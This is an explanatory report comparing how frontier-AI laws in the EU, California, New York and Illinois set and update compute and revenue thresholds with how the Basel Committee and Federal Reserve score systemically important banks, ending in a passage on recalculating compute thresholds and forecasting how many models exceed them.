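# Updating the thresholds in frontier AI rules, and how developers leave a regulatory tier

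## Which AI rules have tiers and how a developer enters one

Some AI laws use tiers to regulate the most advanced AI models, or the companies that build them, more strictly than the rest. A tier is a class of models or firms with its own duties, and a threshold is the line a model or firm must cross to enter it. The European Union set such a threshold in its AI Act, published in July 2024. California and New York followed with their own laws in late 2025, and Illinois in July 2026. All of these laws rely heavily on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and the state laws also consider a company's revenue.

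AI develops fast enough that a threshold set one year can cover the wrong models a few years later. Regulators then have to decide whether to change the threshold, how often to reassess the same models and firms, and under what conditions one can leave the tier. Existing laws cover entry into a tier in much more detail than exit.

### Counting training compute

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Developers train it on text that they have cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As the model processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, another four. Engineers therefore use a rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token:

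training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 1.8 × 10^25, floating-point operations (FLOP). That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP but less than a fifth of California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

This estimate covers only the main training run, and for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, it counts only those parameters. The legal definitions cover more. Recital 111 of the AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51 Classification of General-Purpose AI Models*, includes computation for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model. California's definition, as the California Department of Technology sets it out, covers the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement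 learning or other material modification, but does not mention synthetic data. A developer that uses a lot of computation to generate synthetic data could plausibly get different totals for the same model under the two laws.

Lawmakers worry about what a model can do, and counting training operations is an indirect way to estimate that. Recital 111 calls training compute only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". A stronger, practical reason to count operations is that a developer has to reserve chips well before a large training run, so it can know early whether the run will cross the threshold. Recital 112, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, gives this as a reason for early notification, which lets the provider and the regulator start talking before the model reaches the market. A capability test can't provide such early notice because it requires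 a model to test.

Outsiders can also check a compute figure, at least roughly. Anyone who knows the number of parameters and tokens can do the multiplication above. For those who don't, the AI Act lists substitutes such as the estimated cost, duration or energy use of the training. When California's legislature ordered regular reviews of its definitions, it told the reviewers to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the determination is, and whether parties other than the developer can verify it. Compute does well on all three, though outside checks depend on what developers disclose, and many no longer publish parameter counts.

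### The European Union: models with systemic risk

According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks of their use and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Only the Act's rules for models matter here, and they have two levels.

The lower level covers general-purpose AI models. Under European Commission guidelines, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, that amount of compute is typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large dataset, which would be about 17 trillion tokens by the six-operations rule. The guidelines drew on work by the Commission's research centre, the JRC (2025), including a report on compute thresholds. Providers at this level must document the model, give information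 to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The upper level is for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model enters this level if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

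Recital 111 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The legal test therefore moves with the frontier, while the 10^25 FLOP threshold used as a proxy for it stays fixed until the Commission changes it. A model could cross the threshold and still be well behind the leading models, and this becomes more likely each year as models improve. For this reason, a provider may rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review".

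Designation covers the opposite case, a model that matters despite a modest compute count. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts whose appointment ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reported in June. The criteria are in Annex XIII, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*:

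- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, and the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to;
- reach in the EU's internal market, which the annex presumes to be high once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union;
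- the number of registered end-users.

The annex does not weight these criteria or set a threshold score. The European Commission has written that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that power AI agents. This gives the Commission flexibility, but a provider whose model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP cannot calculate in advance whether the Commission will designate it.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold condition, or of learning that the model will meet it, so the two weeks can begin before training is over. A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used for the original. For a model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP of further training, which is far more than ordinary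 fine-tuning uses.

Once a model is in the upper level, Article 55 requires its provider to:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level;
- track, document and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and other security failures.

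Open-source models lose the exemptions they can have at the lower level. Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but for models already on the market by that date, they have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and require the provider to restrict or withdraw a model, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains.

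Article 52 also obliges the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. It is unclear whether a list exists yet. The Commission's overview of the duties and its FAQ describe the notification procedure but give no list, and neither they nor its account of the enforcement powers names a model designated by decision. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent out its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office therefore evidently has a working idea of who belongs in the tier, but without a public list, outsiders cannot see which models enter or leave it.

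### California, New York and Illinois: large developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its tiers through three definitions, each of which depends on the one before.

A *frontier model* is a foundation model (roughly the American counterpart of the EU's general-purpose model) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A *frontier developer* is a person who has trained or begun training such a model and has used or intends to use that much computing power to train it. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

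The word "intends" means a developer can enter the tier when a training run starts, long before it reaches 10^26 operations. The definition also attributes compute to the person who uses it. A company that lightly fine-tunes another firm's frontier model therefore does not appear to become a frontier developer, since it has itself used far fewer than 10^26 operations.

All frontier developers must publish certain information about new frontier models and report critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state periodic summaries of their assessments of the risks from using frontier models internally. Because of the revenue test, these additional requirements don't apply to a start-up or university that manages one very large training run.

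Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reported that it mirrors both California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, and that it covers models with more than $500 million in annual revenue and "massive computing power" behind their training. Dougherty describes the revenue as the model's, but SB 53 counts the revenue of the developer and its affiliates, and Illinois will do the same if it follows California closely. This matters because a large technology company may earn billions from advertising or cloud services and very little from a particular model.

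Illinois goes further than a pure disclosure law by requiring yearly independent audits as well as risk frameworks, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). The three states' laws are otherwise largely similar. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them all as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. New York's thresholds seem to follow the same pattern of compute plus company size, but a developer near a threshold would have to compare each state's exact wording.

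| Rule | What it measures | Level | What it classifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Training compute and type of output | Above 10^23 FLOP (indicative) | Model | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| EU, model with systemic risk | Capabilities, presumed from training compute; or designation under Annex XIII | Above 10^25 FLOP for the presumption; no fixed level for designation | Model | Notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
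| California, frontier developer | Training compute, used or intended | Above 10^26 operations | Developer | Information on new models, incident reports |
| California, large frontier developer | The same, plus revenue with affiliates | Above $500 million in the preceding calendar year | Developer | The same, plus a published risk framework and summaries of internal-use risk |
| New York | Compute and company size, on a pattern close to California's | Close to California's | Developer | Transparency, safety framework, incident reports |
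| Illinois | Training compute and revenue | "Massive" compute; above $500 million a year | Developer, if it follows California | Risk framework, yearly independent audit, reporting on large-scale harms |

### Classifying a model and classifying a developer

The EU's upper tier covers models, while the American states' upper tiers cover developers, so the two approaches can sort the same companies differently. Suppose a start-up with $40 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and sells access to it in Europe. The model is in the EU's upper tier, and the start-up has all the duties of Article 55. In California, the start-up is a frontier developer but not a large one. A company with $10 billion in revenue whose biggest model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP would also have a model in the EU's upper tier, but the company would be outside California's tiers altogether.

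Further training can only add to the compute used for a model, so a model that has crossed 10^25 FLOP can leave the EU tier only if the Commission raises the threshold or accepts that this particular model does not belong there. A provider can have one model in the tier and another outside it, because each model's compute is counted separately.

In California, a large frontier developer can leave the upper tier because its revenue falls, even if its models are still widely used and no less dangerous than before. If the developer and its affiliates have combined revenue of $490 million in one calendar year, for example, the extra duties lapse for all of its models the next year. It remains a frontier developer, because that definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model and has no expiry date. A firm that trained one such model and then left the business would still meet the definition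 unless the definition itself changed.

"Leaving the tier" can therefore mean that a regulator has reconsidered one model, that a company's revenue has fallen, or that lawmakers have changed the threshold for every developer. These events have very different implications for safety, and a rule that handles one of them well may not handle the others at all.

### The choices behind any tier

Every tier rule has to settle what to measure, where to set the threshold, how to update it, when to measure again, and how a model or firm leaves the tier. The laws are explicit on the first two, though their thresholds differ by a factor of ten, and less complete on the rest. The Commission can amend its threshold, and California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the legislature every year, but neither law contains a formula for calculating the new number. Revenue is measured each calendar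 year because accounts are annual, but the definitions set no comparable date for reassessing a model's capabilities. The EU lets the provider of a designated model request a reassessment after six months, while California's definitions contain no exit procedure.

Banking has the closest long record of how such choices work out. Regulators have scored the systemic importance of the world's largest banks every year since 2011 and used the scores to set extra capital requirements. Banks have moved up, down and out of the resulting tiers, and some have shrunk their measured size just before the measuring date. AI thresholds have not existed long enough for this kind of behaviour to show up.

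## How banks are scored each year

When a very large bank fails, it can cause losses for other banks, clients in many countries and the taxpayers who pay for a rescue. Regulators therefore make such banks hold extra capital, which is money from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Banks subject to this requirement are called global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs. The Basel Committee, where central banks and bank supervisors agree on international standards, scores the candidates every year with a published formula.

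According to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, the score measures how much harm a bank's failure would do to the world's financial system and economy, not how likely the bank is to fail. A large, cautious bank can therefore score higher than a smaller, reckless one. The Committee scores whole banking groups, so moving business into a subsidiary does little to lower a bank's score.

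### The sample and the indicators

Each year the Committee collects data from the world's 75 largest banks, ranked by total exposures (roughly, a bank's assets plus commitments such as guarantees, not adjusted for risk). It adds any banks that national supervisors put forward and the previous year's G-SIBs, unless supervisors agree on a compelling reason to leave a G-SIB out. A G-SIB that shrinks out of the top 75 is therefore normally scored at least once more.

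The formula has five categories, each worth 20% of the score:

- **Size:** total exposures.
- **Cross-jurisdictional activity:** what the bank is owed from outside its home country, and what it owes there.
- **Interconnectedness:** what other financial institutions owe the bank, what it owes them, and the securities it has issued.
- **Substitutability:** services that clients would struggle to get elsewhere. The indicators are securities kept in custody for clients, payments processed, new shares and bonds underwritten, and trading volume.
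- **Complexity:** the face value of derivatives traded outside exchanges, securities held for trading or available for sale, and "Level 3" assets, which have no observable market price.

The thirteen indicators count equally within their categories, except in substitutability, where custody and payments each make up a third of the category's score, and underwriting and trading volume each make up a sixth.

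In the 2019 version of *Global systemically important banks*, the Committee mentioned an alternative to equal weights, a statistical model that estimates each bank's contribution to systemic risk. It judged such models to be at a very early stage and doubted that their results were robust. A simple average, though it looks crude, also lets a bank see which parts of its business raise its score.

### From indicators to a score

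For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's amount by the total for the whole sample and multiplies by 10,000. The result is the bank's share in basis points, or hundredths of a percent:

indicator score = 10,000 × bank's amount ÷ sample total

The indicator scores in a category are averaged with the weights above, and the overall score is the average of the five categories:

G-SIB score = (size + cross-jurisdictional activity + interconnectedness + substitutability, at most 500 + complexity) ÷ 5

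The 2019 version includes an invented bank, with amounts in billions of euros. The bank has twelve indicators because that version predates the trading volume indicator.

| Category | Indicator | Bank | Sample total | Indicator score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 2,000 | 80,000 | 250 |
| Interconnectedness | Owed by financial institutions | 300 | 10,000 | 300 |
| | Owed to financial institutions | 100 | 8,000 | 125 |
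| | Securities outstanding | 200 | 10,000 | 200 |
| Substitutability | Payments | 100,000 | 2,000,000 | 500 |
| | Assets under custody | 20,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| | Underwriting | 5 | 5,000 | 10 |
| Complexity | Derivatives outside exchanges | 30,000 | 800,000 | 375 |
| | Trading and available-for-sale securities | 200 | 5,000 | 400 |
| | Level 3 assets | 40 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Claims | 150 | 20,000 | 75 |
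| | Liabilities | 100 | 20,000 | 50 |

Size scores 250, interconnectedness 208.3, complexity 391.7 and cross-jurisdictional activity 62.5. Substitutability would come to 836.7, mostly because the bank keeps a fifth of all the securities in custody, but the cap reduces it to 500. The total is:

(250 + 208.3 + 500 + 391.7 + 62.5) ÷ 5 = 282.5, rounded to 283

Trading volume would not change this result. Under the newer weights, the other three indicators alone bring the category to 835, well above the cap.

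In 2013 the Committee found that substitutability was affecting banks with a dominant role in payments, underwriting or custody more than the Committee had intended, so it introduced the cap. Without the cap, the invented bank would score 350 and need more capital. The drawback is that once a bank has reached the cap, further growth in custody or payments no longer raises its score, although clients become more dependent on it.

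### Cutoff, buckets and surcharges

A bank with a score of at least 130 is a G-SIB. Above that cutoff, the Committee divides the scale into buckets 100 basis points wide, each with its own surcharge. The surcharge is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. The Basel Committee's *Cut-off score and bucket thresholds (fixed at end-2012)* gives these levels:

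| Bucket | Score | Surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% |

The invented bank belongs in bucket 2. If it had €1,000 billion in risk-weighted assets, it would need €15 billion of capital on top of what every bank must hold. Without the cap on substitutability, it would be in bucket 3 and need €20 billion.

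The Committee left the top bucket empty when it designed the system. The surcharge for that bucket is a full percentage point above that of bucket 4, while the lower steps are half a point each. The Committee explained in an update to *Global systemically important banks* that it did this to discourage banks from becoming even more systemically important. If a bank enters the top bucket, the Committee will add another above it with a higher surcharge, so that even the largest bank has a reason not to grow further.

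The thresholds date from the end of 2012, but they have not gone out of date as a fixed amount of money would, because scores are shares of a total. The banks' shares of each indicator add up to 10,000, however large the banks become. In a sample of 75 banks, the average score before the cap would be about 133, almost exactly the cutoff. Far fewer than half of the banks reach it, because a few very large ones hold much of the total. The official list for 2025 had 29 G-SIBs.

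### Supervisory judgement and the November list

Supervisors can override the formula by adding a bank that scores below 130 or by placing a bank in a higher or lower bucket than its score implies, as the Committee notes on its overview page, *Global systemically important banks: assessment methodology*. They may do so only in exceptional cases, and they must provide well-documented evidence about the damage the bank's failure would do, such as evidence of a major restructuring that the indicators do not capture. Arguments that the bank is unlikely to fail, or that its home country has good procedures for winding up failed banks, do not count.

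A home supervisor needs a stronger justification to ask for a lower surcharge on its own bank than for a higher one, while a foreign supervisor needs more evidence to ask for an increase than for a reduction. The Committee says this is because it sets minimum standards. The arrangement also guards against national supervisors trying to give their own banks an advantage over foreign rivals.

The yearly assessment uses figures from the end of the previous financial year. Supervisors start to collect them in the second quarter, and the Basel Committee checks the data and calculates scores over the summer. It then approves the results, as it did on 2 October 2025 for data from the end of 2024 (Basel Committee, 2025). The Committee passes the results to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators. The Board and national authorities make the final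 decisions, and the Board publishes the list in November, which for most banks is almost eleven months after the date of the figures.

In the November 2026 assessment, BNP Paribas's surcharge rose to 2% and the Japanese bank MUFG's fell to 1%, according to *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* (Walker, 2026). Outsiders can check such results because the Basel Committee (2025) published, alongside the list, everything needed to apply the formula: the sample totals, the cutoff, the bucket thresholds and the indicators of each bank in the sample.

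### The three-yearly review

The rules call for a review of the method every three years, including the cutoff, thresholds and sample size. The current version, which came out of a review that ended in 2018, took effect in January 2021. It added trading volume and included banks' insurance subsidiaries in several indicators.

A scheduled review does not guarantee a change. In the 2018 revision, the Committee committed to look for a better way to measure substitutability at the next review so that it could remove the cap, but the cap was still in the rules in August 2026.

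On 16 October 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) opened a consultation on the method and adopted final measures against window dressing, which means shrinking a measured quantity around the measuring date. One proposal concerns disclosure. Banks with exposures above €200 billion must currently publish their indicators even if they are far below the cutoff. In *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*, Walker (2026) calculated that a €350 billion threshold would spare 24 banks, or 60% of the additional reporting pool.

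The consultation could also entrench special treatment for European banks. Mok (2026) reported in *EU carve-out halves BNP Paribas’ cross-border G-Sib activity* that a carve-out cuts BNP Paribas’ measured cross-border activity by half. The dispute is about what counts as foreign business when several countries share a banking union. A new definition can affect a bank's score as much as a large change in its business.

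### The second American score

The Federal Reserve, which supervises the largest US banking groups, adopted its own version of the system in 2015. It calculates two scores and applies whichever gives the higher surcharge. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) describes both scores in its background section.

Method 1 is essentially the Basel formula with twelve indicators. It alone decides whether a bank is a G-SIB, again at 130 basis points.

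Method 2 applies only to banks that Method 1 has already identified. It replaces substitutability with a measure of short-term wholesale funding, which is money borrowed for short periods from large lenders who may withdraw it quickly in a crisis. For the other four categories, it multiplies the bank's dollar amounts by fixed coefficients. Campbell, Flowers and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, published by the Financial Services Forum, a lobby group for the largest US banks, give the formula behind them:

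coefficient = 2 × 10,000 × indicator's weight ÷ (average sample total for 2012 and 2013 × 1.335)

The 1.335 converts euros to dollars at the average rate for 2011–2013. The factor of 2 doubles the scores. The funding measure has a separate formula:

funding score = 350 × short-term wholesale funding ÷ risk-weighted assets

Method 2 surcharges begin at 1.0% for scores from 130 to 229 and rise by half a point for every further 100 basis points.

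Suppose the sample totals in the worked example are the averages for 2012 and 2013. The bank's four remaining categories contribute 182.5 points to its Basel score, and Method 2 doubles those points to 365. If the bank's short-term wholesale funding equals 20% of its risk-weighted assets, that adds 70 points, for a total of 435 and a surcharge of 2.5%. Method 1 gives a surcharge of 1.5%, so the bank must meet the higher surcharge of 2.5%.

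Suppose every bank in the sample, including this one, grows by 91%, the Forum's figure for the economy's growth in current dollars since 2012. The bank's shares do not change, so its Method 1 score stays at 283. Under Method 2, the 365 points grow to 697. The funding score stays at 70 because it is a ratio and both of its parts grow by the same percentage. The total is now 767, and the surcharge is 4.0%.

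Conversely, if the sample totals rise by half while the bank stays the same size, its Method 1 score falls into the lowest bucket and its Method 2 score does not change.

| Change since the starting year | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 283 (1.5%) | 435 (2.5%) |
| The bank and the sample totals all grow by 91% | 283 (1.5%) | 767 (4.0%) |
| Sample totals grow by 50%, the bank does not | 222 (1.0%) | 435 (2.5%) |

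In the first row, the gap between the two surcharges comes from the design of Method 2, mainly the doubling. In the second row, growth alone has widened the gap from 1.0 to 2.5 percentage points.

Real scores have moved in the same direction, though by less. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, the combined Method 2 scores of the eight US G-SIBs rose by 18%, while their Method 1 scores fell by 3%. In December 2025, JPMorgan's US surcharge was double its Basel surcharge, according to *JP Morgan attracts bigger add-on from Fed's G-Sib scoring* (Migliorato, 2025). *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (Walker, 2026) reported that a year later the gap between US and Basel surcharges was the widest on record, with six US banks facing higher surcharges under US rules.

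The Federal Reserve chose fixed coefficients in 2015 so that a bank's Method 2 score would depend only on its own business, which makes capital planning easier. It acknowledged at the time that economic growth could raise scores without any increase in risk, and committed to re-examining the framework periodically. It proposed revisions in 2023 but has since withdrawn them, and the 2015 coefficients still apply.

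### The 2026 proposal

In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed lowering the Method 2 coefficients and indexing them to economic growth. It also proposed measuring short-term wholesale funding in dollars instead of as a ratio, revising the definitions of several indicators, averaging more of the indicators over the year, and narrowing the steps between surcharges.

The one-time cut would divide the coefficients for size, interconnectedness, complexity and cross-jurisdictional activity by 1.2, a reduction of about 17%. The Federal Reserve chose 1.2 because Method 2 scores have grown about 20 percentage points more than Method 1 scores since the end of 2019. It reasons that US banks have grown roughly in line with their competitors abroad, so the extra rise under Method 2 reflects growth in the economy and financial system rather than greater danger from the banks.

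After that, the coefficients would fall each year in line with nominal gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces, at current prices. To smooth out fluctuations, the Federal Reserve would use three-year averages. If the new rule took effect in 2027, the adjustment published in 2028 would be:

adjustment = average GDP of 2025, 2026 and 2027 ÷ average GDP of 2024, 2025 and 2026

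Suppose GDP in the four years from 2024 to 2027 is 100, 106, 110 and 112. The adjustment is 109.3 ÷ 105.3, or 1.038, so the coefficients fall by a little under 4%, even though the economy grew by less than 2% in the final year. A bank whose indicators had grown by 3.8% would keep the same score. If they had grown more slowly, its score would fall, even though the bank was larger in dollars.

The Federal Reserve would make no adjustment if the three-year average of growth were negative. Without this exception, a long recession would raise the coefficients, and banks would need more capital while losses were reducing it.

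In the proposal, the regulators also ask for comments on an alternative that indexes the coefficients to consumer prices since 2015. This would be consistent with other thresholds in the capital rules, which they plan to index the same way. But prices usually rise more slowly than nominal GDP, so if a bank grew only as fast as the economy, its score would still rise gradually.

Campbell and colleagues estimate that the average surcharge for US G-SIBs would fall from 2.7% to 2.3% under the proposal. For a bank with $1.5 trillion in risk-weighted assets, a cut of 0.4 percentage points would free $6 billion of capital.

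No final rule has followed yet. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, testified on 1 December 2026 that she expected to finalize the surcharge framework shortly but gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). She also announced work on a separate proposal to index the fixed-dollar thresholds in the Federal Reserve's other rules every five years. Some of those thresholds have not changed in four decades, and she believes small banks bear most of the cost.

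### The dispute over the base year

The Financial Services Forum wants a much deeper cut. Campbell and colleagues argue that the coefficients reflect the banking system of 2012 and 2013, so the correction should cover all of the 91% nominal growth since then. They estimate that this would lower the average surcharge to 1.7%, still above the 1.4% Method 1 produces.

After the bank in the worked example has grown by 91%, the Federal Reserve's cut would lower its Method 2 score from 767 to 651 and its surcharge from 4.0% to 3.5%, if the rest of the method stayed the same. The Forum's version would return the score to its original 435 and the surcharge to 2.5%.

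The disagreement is more about which yardstick to use than about whether to start counting in 2012 or 2019. The Federal Reserve compares Method 2 scores with Method 1 scores, and an earlier start would change that comparison very little. It notes that the gap is also about 20 percentage points when measured from the end of 2014, because the two scores moved largely in parallel until 2019. The 91% figure comes from comparing banks with the economy.

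The Forum's own evidence suggests that a correction meant to hold market share constant would be much closer to the Federal Reserve's 20% than to 91%. Campbell and colleagues defend market shares as the sensible way to measure systemic importance, and they calculate that the Method 2 size score of a US bank with a constant global share would have risen by 29%. They don't give exact dates for that rise, and the figure covers only one indicator. A better argument for the full adjustment is that the damage from a bank's failure should be judged against the size of the economy that has to absorb it.

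Better Markets (2026), a non-profit group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, opposes any one-time cut. Its comment letter argues that surcharges should rise because the expected damage from a G-SIB's failure is large and growing. The surcharge is meant to make a G-SIB so much less likely to fail that the expected harm is no greater than for a bank that is not systemically important. Its size therefore depends on which bank serves as the reference. When Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in 2023, the government used a special exception for systemic risk, although neither was a G-SIB. Better Markets concludes that the Federal Reserve should reassess its reference bank. If the ordinary procedures could not handle even those failures, a suitable reference bank would presumably be smaller, which would make the surcharges for G-SIBs higher.

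In its letter, Better Markets also questions where the 1.2 came from. It quotes Bowman's June 2026 testimony to Congress that starting in 2019 "was the compromise that we were able to strike" with other Board members. She added that the Board had looked at going back to 2015, and that some members were uncomfortable with how low the requirements would have become. Better Markets argues that this contradicts the proposal's analytical explanation and could make a final rule vulnerable in court. It wants the Federal Reserve to publish the full analysis or propose the cut again.

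A compromise can still produce a reasonable number, and the 20-point gap appears in the data. But Bowman's account suggests that the Board chose the starting point partly for its effect on capital, which makes it harder to present the factor as a neutral correction for growth.

Better Markets accepts yearly indexing only if the adjustment never exceeds 2% a year. It worries that high GDP growth in a boom would lower the coefficients, and therefore the surcharges, just as risks were building up. US law requires the Federal Reserve to aim for capital requirements that rise in expansions and fall in contractions. The objection has some force, especially since the proposal would suspend the adjustment in a long contraction but not limit it in a boom. However, surcharges would fall only if banks grew more slowly than the three-year average of GDP. The scores of banks that grew faster, as they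 might in a credit boom, would still rise.

The 2% limit would also bring back part of the original problem. If the economy and a bank both grew by 5% a year in current dollars, the part of the bank's score that depends on the coefficients would rise by about a third in ten years.

### Relative and fixed scales

In the EU's AI Act, the threshold of 10^25 FLOP is fixed, like the coefficients in Method 2, but the underlying test of capabilities is relative, like Method 1.

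A relative scale needs little maintenance, but it cannot detect a change that affects every bank equally. If every bank in the sample doubled its derivatives and hard-to-value assets, the financial system would probably be more fragile, yet no score would change. This weakens the Federal Reserve's case for the 1.2. Stable Method 1 scores show that US banks have kept pace with large banks elsewhere, which could be true even if all of these banks had become more dangerous.

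A bank's relative score also depends on events outside its control. The Committee converts all amounts into euros, so a stronger dollar raises the scores of US banks even if their business has not changed. A bank cannot calculate its final score until the others have reported their figures.

A fixed scale lets a bank work out in advance how much capital a new business line will require. But the scale becomes stricter as prices and the economy grow, without anyone deciding that it should. Correcting it later takes a formal decision, which then looks like a concession to the industry. The Federal Reserve is now in this position. A cut that it describes as technical would also release billions of dollars in capital, and both sides are fighting over that release.

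Indexing to GDP falls between the two. If all banks doubled in size while the economy grew by 20%, Method 1 scores would not change, but the indexed part of a Method 2 score would rise by about two-thirds. Indexed scores would therefore reflect banks' growth relative to the economy, but they would not reflect bigger risks taken by banks that hadn't grown, unless those risks showed up in one of the indicators.

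## How to recalculate a compute threshold

The Federal Reserve can propose indexing its coefficients to nominal GDP because that one published figure captures most of the drift. No single figure does this for training compute, because several trends change the right level for a threshold at once, some raising it and others lowering it. A regulator therefore first has to decide which of these trends the threshold should follow.

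### What pushes the right level up or down

Researchers keep improving model designs and training methods, so reaching a given level of ability takes less compute every year. If lawmakers want to cover all models above that level, they have to lower the compute threshold at the same pace.

Cheaper chips and bigger budgets are reasons to raise the threshold, because they let more developers afford to train a model with 10^25 FLOP without making such a model more dangerous. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimated that training spending was growing about 2.6-fold a year and operations per dollar about 1.35-fold, so training compute was growing about 3.5-fold. A developer whose training runs grow that fast, starting from a tenth of the threshold, will cross it in less than two years. Start-ups and universities could then face duties that lawmakers designed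 for a few large companies, and the regulator would have more models to supervise.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) separate these two trends and criticise the AI Act for blurring them. Article 51(3) tells the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary in light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". They think the first phrase makes sense, but they find the second ambiguous and suspect it reflects a misunderstanding. If it refers to cheaper computation, it affects how many developers can reach 10^25 FLOP, but not what a model trained with that much compute can do. Better hardware could therefore justify raising the threshold, which would limit the burden on smaller developers but mean accepting more risk, but it wouldn't justify lowering it.

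Better knowledge of the risks can justify raising or lowering a threshold. Regulators now cover some models because they might be dangerous, and if testing shows that they aren't, regulators can raise the threshold. Heim and Koessler expect this to be the usual result. But tests could also reveal serious dangers in smaller models.

Society's ability to cope also matters. A model that finds software flaws is less dangerous once defenders have used similar models to fix their systems, and more dangerous if many more criminals learn to use it. Article 51(3) mentions only technological developments, and Heim and Koessler see a gap because it leaves out both risk knowledge and social change.

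They also argue that a threshold would need to fall no faster than algorithms improve. This holds only if society is adapting, or at least not becoming more vulnerable. If the number of attackers grew while defences did not improve, a threshold meant to keep risk constant would have to fall faster than that.

Each time a regulator lowers the threshold to account for more efficient algorithms, the rules also cover smaller developers, for whom the duties are a heavier burden. The threshold that best tracks danger may therefore cover more firms than the regulator can supervise.

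### How many models a fixed threshold covers

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed various thresholds by the end of 2028. They used a database of notable models kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, and fitted their forecast to 296 entries from 2017 to 2023. The method has five steps:

1. Total compute for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, with three times as much weight on the lower one. The authors call the weighting subjective.
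2. Developers spend 40% of that compute on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, experiments and other uses.
3. The largest training run of each year takes roughly 5% to 50% of that year's training compute.
4. Models within a factor of ten of the largest take about 90% of the training compute, models in the next factor of ten about 9%, and so on, as in the historical data.
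5. A program draws models at random from each size band until the band's compute runs out, then counts the models above each threshold.

Kumar and Manning ran the program 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table gives the medians, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP, total by year-end | Above 10^26 FLOP, total by year-end | Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year |
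|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

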